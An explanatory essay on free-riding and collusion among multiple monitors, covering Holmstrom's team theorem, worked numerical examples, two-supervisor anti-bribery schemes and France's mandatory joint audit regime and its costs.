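# Free-riding among multiple monitors: economic theory, joint audits and the testing of AI models

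## The free-rider problem when several monitors check the same thing

A company's yearly accounts go to an auditor, an outside accounting firm that looks for errors large enough to mislead investors. Suppose a company hires two competent firms to check the same accounts. Missing a serious error would embarrass both, but each knows that the other is looking too. An extra day checking the stock records costs a firm the same as if it worked alone, but the benefit is smaller because the other firm might have caught the error anyway. If both miss it, they share the blame. Each firm therefore has a reason to stop earlier than it would alone, and whether the two find more errors than a single firm would depends on how much earlier they stop.

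Economists call it free-riding when someone puts in less effort because they can benefit from the effort of others. It can arise among monitors of any kind, meaning anyone whose job is to check another party's work or claims. Examples include banks that lend jointly to one borrower, programmers who review the same piece of code, and organisations that test the same AI model. In *Joint Audit*, Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013) describe free-riding between auditors as one relying on the other's work, which makes the audit evidence less reliable. They think it is most likely when one of the two is a small and less efficient firm. They listed laboratory experiments on the question as future work.

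Gaps and duplication can look like free-riding from outside. A gap is something no monitor has the job of checking, and duplication is several monitors repeating the same work without learning much more. US federal grants in the 1970s had both problems. For *Grant Auditing* (1979), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, followed 73 grant recipients over four fiscal years. Of the $3.7 billion these recipients received, 80 percent had not been audited by the federal agencies or anyone acting for them. The 73 were not a random sample, so that figure may not hold for grants in general. One recipient held 23 grants from five agencies and had no audit of any grant from 1974 through 1977. Another, also with money from five agencies, had 19 audits by six organisations in under two and a half years. This could happen without anyone shirking, because each agency looked after its own grants and did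 not coordinate with the rest. GAO's remedy was a single coordinated audit of each recipient. Coordination does much less against free-riding, where everyone knows who has the job and the problem is how hard they work at it.

### Joint, shared, dual and double audits

Audits with more than one firm take several forms, and the risk of free-riding differs among them. In a joint audit, as Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues define it, two or more independent auditors plan the audit together, divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single report, for which they are jointly liable. In a double audit, each firm does all the work. In a dual audit, each firm examines a distinct set of financial information and issues its own opinion.

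In a shared audit, one firm audits the group accounts and usually some of the group's components, while other firms audit the remaining components, according to *Shared and joint audits*, a guide from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. The UK government once proposed to require a version of this for the 350 largest listed companies. Under the proposal, as quoted by the UK Shareholders' Association (UKSA, 2026), a lead firm "bears the overall liability" for the group audit, and a smaller "Challenger" firm conducts a meaningful proportion of the audits of the group's companies.

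Usage of these terms varies. *Joint Audit in the UK*, by Forvis Mazars, an audit firm that favours joint audits, treats "dual" and "shared" audits as the same thing. The risk of free-riding depends on whether one firm can catch what another has missed, so the arrangement matters more than its label. In joint and double audits one firm can do this, so each can rely on the other. Firms in dual and shared audits mostly examine different things, so the more immediate risk is that neither checks something where their areas meet, although the lead firm in a shared audit may still rely too heavily on what the other firm reports about a subsidiary.

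### Holmstrom's theorem

The standard account of why groups shirk is by the economist Bengt Holmstrom. His *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies a group whose members each choose their own effort while everyone else can observe only the group's joint output. There are *n* members, and member *i* chooses an effort *a*ᵢ at a private cost *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ). Together, the efforts produce an output *x*, measured in money, which rises smoothly with each member's effort. Members care only about their pay minus the cost of their effort. A sharing rule gives member *i* the payment *s*ᵢ(*x*), and it balances the budget if the payments add up to exactly *x* for every *x*.

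Efforts are efficient if they maximize output minus the total cost of effort, and we assume that this requires some effort from everyone. Holmstrom proved that with two or more members, no budget-balancing rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no member gains by changing only his own effort. Under any such rule, at least one member does better by shirking.

At the efficient point, the last bit of effort costs a member just what it adds to output, so a member who slackens enough to lower output by one dollar saves himself about one dollar's worth of effort. To deter him, the rule must cut his pay by at least that much. Because nobody can tell who slackened, it has to cut the pay of all *n* members by about a dollar each, or *n* dollars in total. But the payments must add up to output, which has fallen by only one dollar, so total pay can fall by only one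 dollar too. With two or more members, the rule therefore cannot cut everyone's pay by enough to deter slackening.

A quicker proof uses the slope of each member's payment. Efficiency requires each member to gain a full dollar from each extra dollar of output, but budget balance lets the members gain only one dollar in total. Border (2004), whose lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* fill in the details of Holmstrom's proof, calls the quicker proof a fake proof because it covers only smooth sharing rules. The argument about cutting everyone's pay also covers rules with sudden jumps.

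Jumps matter because they can solve the free-rider problem when the group does not have to share out all its output. Each member could receive a fixed sum that a little more than compensates him for his effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short by any amount. The fixed sums add up to less than the output. A member who slackens even a little loses all his pay, so full effort is an equilibrium. Holmstrom argued that this creates a new role for an owner or principal, who runs a scheme that does not balance the budget, and gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the partners.

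Rasmusen (1987) observed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that after a poor result under this scheme, all the members would rather tear up the contract and share the output. To bind themselves, they need an outsider to collect the forfeited output, but that outsider then profits when the group fails. Rasmusen also showed that the theorem depends on members being indifferent to risk. If they dislike risk enough, or can pay large enough fines, a contract can balance the budget and still secure full effort by punishing members at random after a bad result. The version that works most widely, which he named the "massacre" contract, punishes everyone except one randomly chosen member, who takes the entire output.

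Better measurement is a less harsh solution. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, gives a condition under which full effort and a balanced budget can generally go together. The total number of separate effort choices the members make, divided by one less than the number of members, must be smaller than the number of separate dimensions in which output can vary. Two auditors with one effort choice each would need at least three such dimensions. Auditors fall far short of this if their only visible joint result is whether an error surfaced later. Where working papers record who tested what, the theorem's central assumption is already weaker. Schemes that reward one supervisor for exposing another also depend on getting information about individuals, and Holmstrom argued that competition between agents is valuable only as a source of such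 information.

### A worked example

This example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A fault is present, and missing it costs 100. A monitor must spend 100*p*² on effort to find it with probability *p*, so each additional percentage point of probability costs more than the last. If two monitors work independently, they both miss the fault with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

A single monitor who bears the whole loss minimises 100(1 − *p*) + 100*p*². The minimum is at *p* = 0.5, so this monitor finds half the faults.

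If two monitors bear 50 each, monitor 1 minimises 50(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) + 100*p*₁², which gives *p*₁ = (1 − *p*₂)/4, so it does less when monitor 2 does more. Monitor 2 faces the same problem, and the two choices are consistent only at 0.2 each. Together they find 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, well below what one monitor found alone.

If each monitor must instead pay the full 100 when a fault gets through, the rule becomes *p*₁ = (1 − *p*₂)/2, and both choose one third. Together they find 56 percent of faults. A planner choosing both efforts to minimise the loss plus the total effort would pick the same values.

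| Arrangement | Effort of each | Faults found | Expected loss | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor bears 100 | 0.50 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Two monitors bear 50 each | 0.20 | 36% | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| Two monitors bear 100 each | 0.33 | 56% | 44 | 22 | 67 |

Two monitors who split the loss find fewer faults than one monitor, but the total cost of checking and losses is lower. The cost of checking rises steeply with thoroughness, so two monitors working lightly spend 8 between them, while one working hard spends 25. That saving of 17 outweighs the extra 14 in losses. A lower detection rate therefore doesn't by itself make an arrangement worse. But the comparison assumes that 100 is the whole harm from a missed fault. If a missed fault costs the public 200 while the monitors answer for only 100 between them, the total is 125 with one monitor and 136 with two. The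 single monitor becomes the better arrangement once the true harm passes about 121.

The planner would also cut each monitor's effort when a second is added, from 0.5 to a third, so a drop in individual effort is not by itself a sign of trouble. The loss comes from the further fall to 0.2. Knowing only that auditors put in fewer hours when a second firm is present is therefore not enough to distinguish shirking from a sensible division of labour.

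The logic of Holmstrom's theorem carries over to how the loss is charged, although his basic result leaves out the chance involved in detection. Each monitor must face the full loss of 100 to choose one third, and two monitors who split that loss cannot both face all of it. Charging each of them 100 breaks the budget, because they pay 200 for a loss of 100 and someone else has to receive the difference. The monitors would want higher fees to accept this, since each expects to bear about 56 in effort and payments when each pays in full, compared with 36 when they split the loss. How closely actual liability rules match either arrangement is both a legal and an economic question.

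Charging every monitor the full loss does not guarantee that more monitors are better. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) analysed any number of monitors who each suffer the whole penalty for a missed error. Adding a monitor makes each one more likely to miss the error, and whether the group becomes more reliable depends on how fast the cost of vigilance rises. Extra monitors help if a one percent rise in a monitor's miss rate lowers the cost of a small further improvement by more than one percent, and do harm if it lowers that cost by less. They make no difference in the borderline case, where each halving of the miss rate costs the same amount. In the worked example, extra monitors help. A third monitor who also bears the full loss of 100 raises detection from 56 to 61 percent, whereas three monitors who split the loss detect only 33 percent.

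### Total effort, best shot and weakest link

All this assumes that separate efforts combine in one particular way. Economists who studied public goods had long taken the total supply to be the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule the smallest contribution decides the outcome, and under the best-shot rule the largest one does. All three can apply to auditing. If two firms test different invoices from the same large pile, the outcome depends roughly on the total number they test. If the accounts depend on one difficult valuation, the more thorough analysis decides the outcome and the weaker one adds nothing. And if an error shows up only when the two sides of a transaction between subsidiaries are compared, with a different firm auditing each side, whether it is found depends on the less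 careful firm.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes what self-interested parties do under each rule, with the security of computer systems in mind. The parties differ in how much they gain from a working system and in their unit cost of effort, which is constant. Under the total-effort rule, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. Effort is too low because that party ignores what the others gain. It may also be the wrong party to do the work, since the efficient choice is the one with the lowest unit cost. Adding more identical parties doesn't change the total effort, though the efficient total rises with every party who benefits. In the worked example, both monitors do something only because each increase in thoroughness costs more than the last. The best-shot rule leads to the same outcome, with one party doing all the work.

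Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful party, but anyone who does less lowers the whole result. Varian found a range of equilibria, from no effort at all up to the level that suits the least motivated party. If the parties are identical, the highest of these is also the efficient one, and free-riding disappears. If they differ, reliability tends to fall as the group grows, because each newcomer may be a new weakest link. Under the total-effort rule, reliability tends to rise with group size, because a newcomer may be more motivated than anyone so far.

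When one party moves first and the other can see what it did, total-effort reliability is no higher than when both move at once, and it can be lower. A party with much at stake can move first, do nothing, and leave the job to a partner who cares less and will do less. Varian advises anyone who wants the most security to let the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio go first. Under the weakest-link rule, moving in turn helps because it selects the best of the many equilibria.

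The example with the fault worth 100 gives different results under the different rules, as the table below shows. Effort still costs 100*p*², and only the chance of detection changes. The best-shot figures are for the equilibrium in which one monitor does the work, and the weakest-link figures are for the highest equilibrium.

| How the efforts combine | Each bears 50: found, total cost | Each bears 100: found, total cost | Lowest possible total cost |
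|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort (*p*₁ + *p*₂) | 50%, 62.5 | 100%, 50 | 50 |
| Independent checks, as above | 36%, 72 | 56%, 67 | 67 |
| Best shot (the larger *p*) | 25%, 81 | 50%, 75 | 75 |
| Weakest link (the smaller *p*) | 25%, 87.5 | 50%, 100 | 87.5 |

Splitting the loss is harmful in the first three rows but not in the last. In the last row, monitors who bear 50 each already choose the efficient effort, and charging each of them 100 makes them spend too much. This is consistent with Holmstrom's theorem, which assumes that output rises with every member's effort. Under the weakest-link rule, one monitor's extra effort achieves nothing on its own. A remedy that works for two firms checking the same accounts can therefore do harm when each firm checks half of a transaction.

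Few real cases fit either of Hirshleifer's two rules exactly. Cornes (2007) treats the rules as the end points of a range, with "weaker link" and "better shot" situations in between. In the weaker-link situations, the many equilibria reduce to one. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, provide evidence that people respond to the rule. In their experiments, with players moving in sequence, free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot, as the theory predicts. They began from the observation that people free-ride far less than traditional theory implies, which is a reason to trust the direction of these models' predictions more than their magnitude.

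### When the monitors make the same mistakes

The formula (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) holds only if the monitors' errors are independent, meaning that one monitor's miss doesn't change the chance that the other misses too. Auditors who have the same training, follow the same standards and read documents from the same client are unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose each of two monitors misses half the faults. If their errors are independent, 25 percent of faults get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the figure is 40 percent. If their errors overlap completely, it is 50 percent, and the second monitor catches nothing that the first missed.

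Correlation between monitors' errors also changes how hard they work. When the errors overlap completely, and the more thorough monitor catches everything the other would have caught, independent checks become the best-shot case, and one monitor has no reason to do anything. In the table above, the total cost is then 81 if two monitors split the loss, which is worse than the 75 for a single monitor who bears it all. When the two look for different kinds of fault and never overlap, the case becomes one of total effort, and the same split costs only 62.5. Giving monitors different methods therefore lets the second one catch more and gives it more reason to work.

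The political scientist Scott Sagan analysed correlated failure and shirking together in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which discusses the rush to post more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argued that more guards could reduce security for three reasons: guards may shirk because colleagues are present, the organisation may take more risks because it feels protected, and a single cause may disable several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-mode error. For example, one of the added guards may be an accomplice of the attackers. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode error could make the whole system less secure as guards were added, whereas shirking mainly wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse.

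The harm from shirking depends on how much each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness. In Sagan's version, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards provide no protection. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) starts from the same 75 percent but multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 with each addition. If guards succeed or fail independently, protection in Sagan's version peaks at 84 percent with two guards, while in Bunn's it reaches about 92 percent with five and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, protection climbs to nearly 100 percent and stays there well past a dozen guards. Bunn knew of no public data that would show which curve is right, and he thought reasoning from first principles could not decide it. He proposed measuring the effect in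 the mock attacks that US nuclear plants already had to undergo, but cautioned that guards who know they are being tested are the least likely to shirk.

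## Two supervisors rewarded for exposing each other

Economists call it collusion when a monitor finds a fault and then takes a bribe from the party it is checking to keep quiet. This is worse than slacking, and it is where the theoretical case for a second monitor is strongest, because a bribe to one monitor is wasted if another reports the fault.

The economist Jean Tirole opened the study of this problem in 1986. In his model, a principal, such as a company's shareholders, hires an agent, such as its manager, and a supervisor to report on the agent. Earlier theory had mostly assumed that supervisors report whatever they see, but Tirole's supervisor looks after his own interests, and the agent can bribe him to hide what he saw. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) added a second, equally corruptible supervisor and had the two watch each other,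 which avoids the need for an endless chain of supervisors, each watching the one before.

### The bribe, the reward and the punishment

The agent in this model is either productive or unproductive, and only he knows which. A productive agent can pretend to be unproductive, so the principal ends up paying him more than the job requires. This surplus, which economists call his rent, is 100 here. An unproductive agent earns no rent. A supervisor who visits the agent immediately sees which type he is and obtains proof, which lets the principal take the rent back.

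A productive agent will pay a supervisor up to 100 for a false report. With only one supervisor, the principal can match that offer only by paying 100 for a true report, so the supervisor receives everything the principal would have recovered. Kofman and Lawarrée call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme, and it leaves the principal no better off.

Now suppose the principal sends two supervisors at the same time. If their reports agree, the principal pays them only their wages. If they disagree, the one who told the truth can prove it and collects a reward of 60, while the liar suffers a punishment as bad for him as losing 60. The punishment might be prison or disgrace, so it can exceed what he could pay in cash. The agent offers each supervisor 50 to lie, which uses up the agent's whole rent. The table shows what each supervisor gets on top of his wage, with supervisor 1 listed first.

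| | Supervisor 2 tells the truth | Supervisor 2 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 tells the truth | 0, 0 | 60, −10 |
| Supervisor 1 lies | −10, 60 | 50, 50 |

If supervisor 1 expects his colleague to tell the truth, lying brings him the bribe of 50 minus the punishment of 60, a loss of 10, so he does better by being honest. If he expects his colleague to lie, honesty is still better because exposing the colleague earns him 60, while lying earns him the bribe of 50. In general, truth-telling by both is an equilibrium if the punishment is at least as large as the bribe, and lying by both is not an equilibrium if the reward is larger than the bribe. The supervisors are in a prisoner's dilemma because each does better by telling the truth whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both lied.

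Dividing the bribes unevenly doesn't help the agent. A supervisor can earn 60 by exposing a colleague who lies, so the agent would have to pay each supervisor at least 60, or 120 in total, to protect a rent of 100. The principal never pays the reward, because both supervisors tell the truth. He recovers the 100 at the cost of two wages, without having to find an honest supervisor. If the reward exceeded the rent, however, the agent and a supervisor could profit by arranging an exposure and sharing the reward.

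### Why an occasional second visit fails

Sending two supervisors every time is expensive, and Kofman and Lawarrée suspect that this is why such schemes are uncommon. It would be cheaper to send the second supervisor only sometimes and punish liars more severely to compensate, but they showed that this can fail no matter how severe the punishment is.

In this version the supervisors go one after the other. If the first reports a productive agent, the principal doesn't send a second. If he reports an unproductive one, the principal sends a second supervisor with some probability, say one half. Neither supervisor knows whether he is the first or the second. Suppose that each expects the other to take bribes. Then neither expects to be exposed, so the size of the punishment doesn't affect the decision. Refusing a bribe pays only if the supervisor is second, since only then is there a colleague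 to expose. There is one second visit for every two first visits, so the chance of being second is one in three, and refusing is worth a third of 60, or 20. The agent expects to pay 1.5 bribes on average and can afford up to about 67 for each, so he can easily offer more than 20.

In another equilibrium, everyone expects honesty and a large punishment does deter. But the agent and the supervisors all do better in the corrupt one, so Kofman and Lawarrée expect them to end up there.

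Always telling the supervisors their positions doesn't help. The second supervisor knows that the first has lied, and asks for 60 to stay silent. The first knows that the agent will pay this, so he doesn't fear exposure and will lie for a tiny bribe, which leaves the agent with nearly 40.

Telling the second supervisor his position only some of the time, at random, works if the agent and the first supervisor don't know whether he has been told. An informed second supervisor can collect 60 for certain, so the agent would have to offer every second supervisor 60 to be safe. But the agent would be tempted to offer less and gamble that the second supervisor is uninformed. The first supervisor therefore risks exposure and wants a bribe that covers that risk. If the reward and the punishment are large enough, the agent can't afford the bribes.

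The saving in second visits may be small. With a rent of 100 and a reward of 60, Kofman and Lawarrée's conditions require a second visit after more than two thirds of reports that the agent is unproductive, whatever the punishment. If second visits follow 90 percent of these reports and the principal informs one second supervisor in five, the punishment must exceed 216. With a reward of 90, second visits after 30 percent of the reports are enough, provided that the principal informs half of the second supervisors and the punishment exceeds 477. Kofman and Lawarrée offered their negative result to show how much difference a little uncertainty can make. They did not claim that it was robust, since a reward above the rent would overturn it.

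### Honest outsiders and divided regulators

An honest outsider makes occasional checks much simpler. In the earlier *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) let shareholders choose between an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who is costly but never colludes. The best contract may send in the external auditor at random. The manager cannot bribe that auditor, so there is no need to manipulate what the auditor knows. In this model, a manager who faces a heavier punishment will offer a larger bribe to escape it, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. The punishment in the two-supervisor model falls on the supervisor, so raising it doesn't have this side effect.

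*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), by the same two economists, considers a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To prevent collusion, the principal must reward both types for refusing bribes, even though the honest ones would have refused anyway. If he tolerates collusion, the dishonest ones weaken deterrence. The principal may also be unable to commit to auditing. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can then be useless, even when fraud is punished very heavily, and they derived a demand for independent external auditors from this result.

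Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, divided the work among several corruptible regulators instead of relying on an honest party. A regulator who holds only part of the information can offer the firm less in return for a bribe, because he can't guarantee that its secret will stay hidden.

*Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) works through a simple version. Suppose a firm with low costs earns a rent of 100 as long as the government doesn't learn of them, and two independent tests each reveal the low costs half the time. At least one test succeeds in three cases out of four, so a single regulator who runs both has evidence to hide that often. If he would receive the full value of any bribe, the government must pay him 100 in each of those cases to keep him honest, or 75 on average. If a different regulator runs each test, the firm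 gains nothing by bribing one of them when both tests succeed, since the other will report. The firm has reason to bribe a regulator only when exactly one test succeeds, which happens half the time, so the government's average payment falls to 50.

The whole saving comes from cases in which both regulators know the same thing. For a given chance that at least one test succeeds, more overlap therefore means a larger saving, and with complete overlap the government need not pay the regulators anything for their honesty. Kofman and Lawarrée's two supervisors, who both see the whole truth, are the extreme case. A second monitor who catches exactly what the first one catches is the ideal check on a colleague who might take bribes, but does not catch any faults the first one missed. Catching more faults requires monitors who look at different things or use different methods, so anyone who hires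 two monitors has to decide whether bribery or missed faults are the greater danger.

Some evidence supports the argument about separation. Marín Uribe and Sicotte, in *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?*, studied how investors reacted when the United States split its maritime agency in two. They found strong evidence that investors expected the split to hurt ocean carriers, the firms that stood to gain from a friendly regulator, and some evidence that exporting industries benefited. This fits the theory, but it measures what investors expected, not how the agencies later behaved. The reform also divided duties between the agencies rather than having both check the same work. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, make a theoretical case for separating those who monitor a risky firm before an accident from those who investigate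 afterwards. In their model, this separation makes an investigation more likely and helps to prevent capture.

### When looking takes effort

Kofman and Lawarrée assume that supervisors learn the truth without any effort. They set shirking aside as a separate problem from bribery, and they also rule out a supervisor framing an innocent agent. A wrong report in their model can therefore only result from a bribe. A real monitor who reports no fault may have taken a bribe, barely looked, or looked hard and missed a fault, and the principal often can't tell which.

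Rewarding exposure can still increase effort. In the earlier example, a fault is present and a monitor spends 100*p*² to find it with probability *p*. Suppose that if only one monitor finds the fault, the other pays it 60. Monitor 1's expected gain from these payments is 60*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) − 60*p*₂(1 − *p*₁), which simplifies to 60(*p*₁ − *p*₂). Each monitor's best level of effort no longer depends on the other's, so each chooses a probability of 0.3. Together they find 51 percent of faults, compared with 36 percent when they split a loss of 100. The payments also balance, since one monitor's loss is the other's gain. Holmstrom's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the scheme uses information about who found what.

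This scheme fines careful monitors for honest mistakes. In 21 percent of cases, monitor 1 loses 60 because it misses a fault that monitor 2 finds, even though it worked exactly as hard as it was meant to. Penalties large enough to stop bribery would make these mistakes much more expensive, and firms would want higher fees or refuse the work.

The agent may also bribe a supervisor not to investigate, rather than to report falsely, which leaves the supervisor with no evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two types of collusion in a model of hierarchical agency*, extended Tirole's hierarchy to include costly supervision and this kind of bribe. They found that the principal can ignore the danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. That condition may hold for counting stock in a warehouse, but it's much less plausible for a disputed valuation.

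Another way to restore effort is to have monitors search for opposite things. Laffont summarises an argument by Dewatripont and Tirole about a government that can reward its investigators only according to the decision it finally takes. An investigator who has found evidence for a project has no reason to look for evidence against it, because finding some would cancel the decision that earns the reward. Two investigators avoid this conflict if one looks for evidence in favour and the other for evidence against. This argument accounts for the effort that searching takes, but it supports giving two people different jobs rather than having both do the same one.

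### Supervisors who talk and meet again

Kofman and Lawarrée note that their scheme requires the principal to keep the supervisors from communicating, and that collusion becomes more likely if the same game is repeated. With the numbers above, a supervisor who exposes a colleague gets 60 instead of 50, but loses 50 on every later job if this ends their cooperation. Two supervisors who always work together can therefore keep lying as long as each values the next job at more than a sixth of the present one.

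Repetition can also bring back shirking, even without a bribe. In the example with effort, each monitor spends 9 on checking, and the payments between them cancel out on average. If both agree to do nothing, each saves the 9. A monitor that breaks the agreement gains 9 once, then loses 9 on each later job because the two return to competing. The agreement holds if both value the next job at least half as much as the present one. Firms that audit the same client every year can easily meet this condition.

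Laffont thought the major weakness of this line of argument was its assumption that separated regulators don't collude with each other. In his model, each regulator must decide about a bribe before learning what the other has seen. If they can coordinate their offers, the average payment in the numerical example rises back from 50 to 75, and separation saves nothing. He expected coordination to be imperfect, because regulators will find it hard to strike a bargain when neither is sure what the other knows. But he warned that people who supervise each other can easily trade favours.

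The mechanism suits joint auditors poorly. They have to talk to each other and may work together for years. They issue only one report, whereas Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme catches a liar by comparing two. Each firm also sees mainly its own part of the accounts. The cross-review in French joint audits lets each firm see the other's work, but it is the kind of mutual supervision that Laffont warned about. Tax inspection is a better fit. Kofman and Lawarrée suggested their scheme for the US Internal Revenue Service, where the law makes it almost impossible for outsiders to investigate suspected misconduct. An agency with thousands of inspectors can pick two who have never met and are unlikely to work together again.

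## France: two auditors required by law since 1966

France has required joint audits since 24 July 1966, when a new companies law made every company that raised money from the public appoint two auditors. *Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021), a review for the Dutch finance ministry, traces the aims of the rule to the parliamentary debates of 1965 and 1966. Legislators wanted more transparent accounts and less fraud, and they expected managers to find it harder to collude with two auditors than with one. The rule was therefore meant largely to prevent the kind of collusion that Tirole later modelled, rather than to catch more unintentional errors.

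A law of 1 March 1984 extended the requirement to all companies that must publish consolidated accounts, which combine the figures of a parent company and its subsidiaries. The requirement now also covers banks, finance companies, investment firms and political parties above certain sizes, according to H3C's *Le co-commissariat aux comptes* (2022). H3C was the French audit regulator until H2A replaced it in 2024.

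Most French audits still involve one firm. H2A's *Suivi du marché du contrôle légal des comptes* (2025) counted about 200,000 organisations with a statutory audit in 2024, of which 5.3 percent had joint auditors. Among public-interest entities, a legal category made up mainly of listed companies, banks and insurers, the share was about 57 percent. The 374 listed companies outside banking and insurance had 710 audit appointments, or nearly two each. The 565 insurers had only 732, so most had a single auditor.

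### Two signatures from one firm

The 1966 law required two auditors but did not require them to be independent of each other. A partner in an audit firm could also hold appointments in his own name. In *Commissaires aux comptes*, a written question to the justice minister in June 1993, the member of parliament Jean-Jacques Hyest said that some companies had therefore appointed a firm together with one of its own partners, or two partners of the same firm. Such a pair shared the firm's methods, its profits and its interest in keeping the client. In terms of the theory, the pair was a single monitor, so there was little free-riding, but managers also had only one party to win over.

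In the late 1980s the COB, then the stock market regulator, accepted pairs of auditors from the same firm. The auditor Dominique Ledouble recalled its reasons in Banque Stratégie's *Sous les quatre yeux des commissaires aux comptes* (2003). The COB thought that no other country required two auditors (Denmark did), that the second auditor was often there only for show, and that no empirical study had shown the system to work. The national body of auditors replied that same-firm pairs disregarded the law. It also wanted as many members as possible to keep access to large clients, which mergers between audit firms were threatening.

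The COB changed its mind in the early 1990s. Its president and the president of the auditors' body set up a working group under Yves Le Portz, which met from March to July 1992 and proposed to end the practice. Some large French and international firms disagreed, and Hyest cited press reports that they were preparing to get around the proposed rules. He asked the minister what the law meant. In July 1993 the minister said that the auditors had to be independent of each other as well as of the company, and that they could not belong to the same firm or, subject to any court ruling, the same network. Without the condition on networks, a firm could have kept both appointments by passing one to an affiliate. The auditors' code of ethics now contains the ban, and it also forbids shared managers and financial ties between the two firms.

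### One audit under NEP 100

Two independent firms can still leave most of the work to one of them, so a professional standard from 2007, NEP 100, sets out how joint auditors must work together. As an example, an imaginary retail group has firms A and B as its auditors, and its accounts depend mainly on its stock, its shop leases and a foreign subsidiary.

Each firm first studies the business on its own, judges where serious errors are most likely, and sets a materiality threshold, the size of error that would change a reader's view of the accounts. Suppose A worries most about the value of the stock and B about the subsidiary. If they had started together, B might have adopted A's view and missed the same things, so starting separately makes their mistakes less correlated.

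The firms then compare their assessments, settle on a common threshold, and decide which tests the audit needs and who will do them. A might take the stock and the leases, and B the subsidiary and the group's debts. They must balance the division in both hours and staff experience. The regulator, H3C, presumes balance if neither firm has more than 60 percent of the hours and fees, and imbalance if one has more than 70 percent (*Joint Audit in France*, 2022). Firms that cannot agree on their shares must take the dispute to the head of their regional professional body.

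After the tests, the two firms cross-review each other's work. B reads A's file on the stock and checks whether A did the work they had planned, whether the evidence is sufficient and whether the conclusion follows from it. If B is not satisfied, it has to decide what further work is needed. A does the same with B's file, and each keeps a record of its review. The firms present their findings to management together and sign one report. If they still disagree about the accounts, the report gives both opinions with reasons. An appointment normally lasts six years, and during that time the firms regularly revise who does what, so B may eventually test the stock that A used to test.

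A firm can also save effort on the cross-review. Ledouble wrote that auditors skip it for lack of time, out of too much trust, or by choice. He argued that the audit may then be worse than one by a single firm, because neither signatory asks the questions that preparing the whole file might have prompted.

Some auditors neglect the cross-review. H2A's *Rapport annuel 2025* describes disciplinary decisions in which its sanctions commission called the cross-review a key element of joint audit and ruled that auditors must complete it before they file their report. The regulator has prioritized balance and cross-review in its inspections for many years. H3C concluded in *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* that the vast majority of joint audits were now balanced and effective. It was partly judging the results of its own supervision, and gave no figures for how often inspectors found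 the review missing or inadequate.

### What French companies pay

Paul André and colleagues compared listed companies in France, Italy and the United Kingdom from 2007 to 2011. Dijkgraaf and colleagues report that audit fees were about 40 percent higher in France. Abnormal accruals, the part of a company's non-cash earnings that a statistical model does not explain, were no smaller there. By that weak measure, French companies paid more for audits of the same quality.

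IFAC, the worldwide federation of accountancy bodies, compared audit fees as a percentage of company revenue from 2013 to 2018. France had the highest average in Europe, about twice the level in Germany, Spain and Italy. A narrower study compared 110 large French companies that had joint auditors in 2017 with members of Britain's FTSE 100 index, none of which had joint auditors. The French companies paid between 10 and 28 percent more, except for the very largest, where the difference disappeared. Dividing fees by revenue is a crude adjustment, because smaller companies and those with complicated accounts tend to pay more per euro of revenue. A national average therefore depends partly on which companies a country has.

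Supporters of joint audit give lower figures. H3C cites estimates of 10 to 30 percent for the extra cost, and considers that a fair price for better audits. Forvis Mazars, which earns part of its income from joint audits, puts the extra cost at 2.5 to 5 percent of total audit costs, an estimate it tested on two large French groups. Two groups are too few to be conclusive, and the firm chose how to count. Its figure also covers only the extra time auditors spend on working jointly, whereas a comparison between countries includes everything that makes a French audit more expensive. If the extra time costs only 5 percent, most of a 40 percent gap must have some other explanation.

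The higher fees in France have at least three possible explanations. The two firms may charge for coordination, or for the risk of having to pay for each other's mistakes, since both sign the report. Fees may also be higher for reasons unrelated to joint audit, such as hourly rates. Or the two firms may do more checking than one firm would. Only extra checking would be evidence against free-riding, and fees alone cannot show which explanation is right.

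### Whether French audits are better

Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues (2021), in *Mandatory Joint Audit and Audit Quality*, thought the comparison with Italy and Britain might mislead because the mix of large and small companies probably differed between countries. They studied Europe's biggest listed companies instead, reasoning that a second firm's expertise should help most where the accounts are complex. Their sample, drawn from the S&P Europe 350 index without its financial companies, had 2,013 yearly observations from 2009 to 2016, 282 of them French and the rest from 15 other countries.

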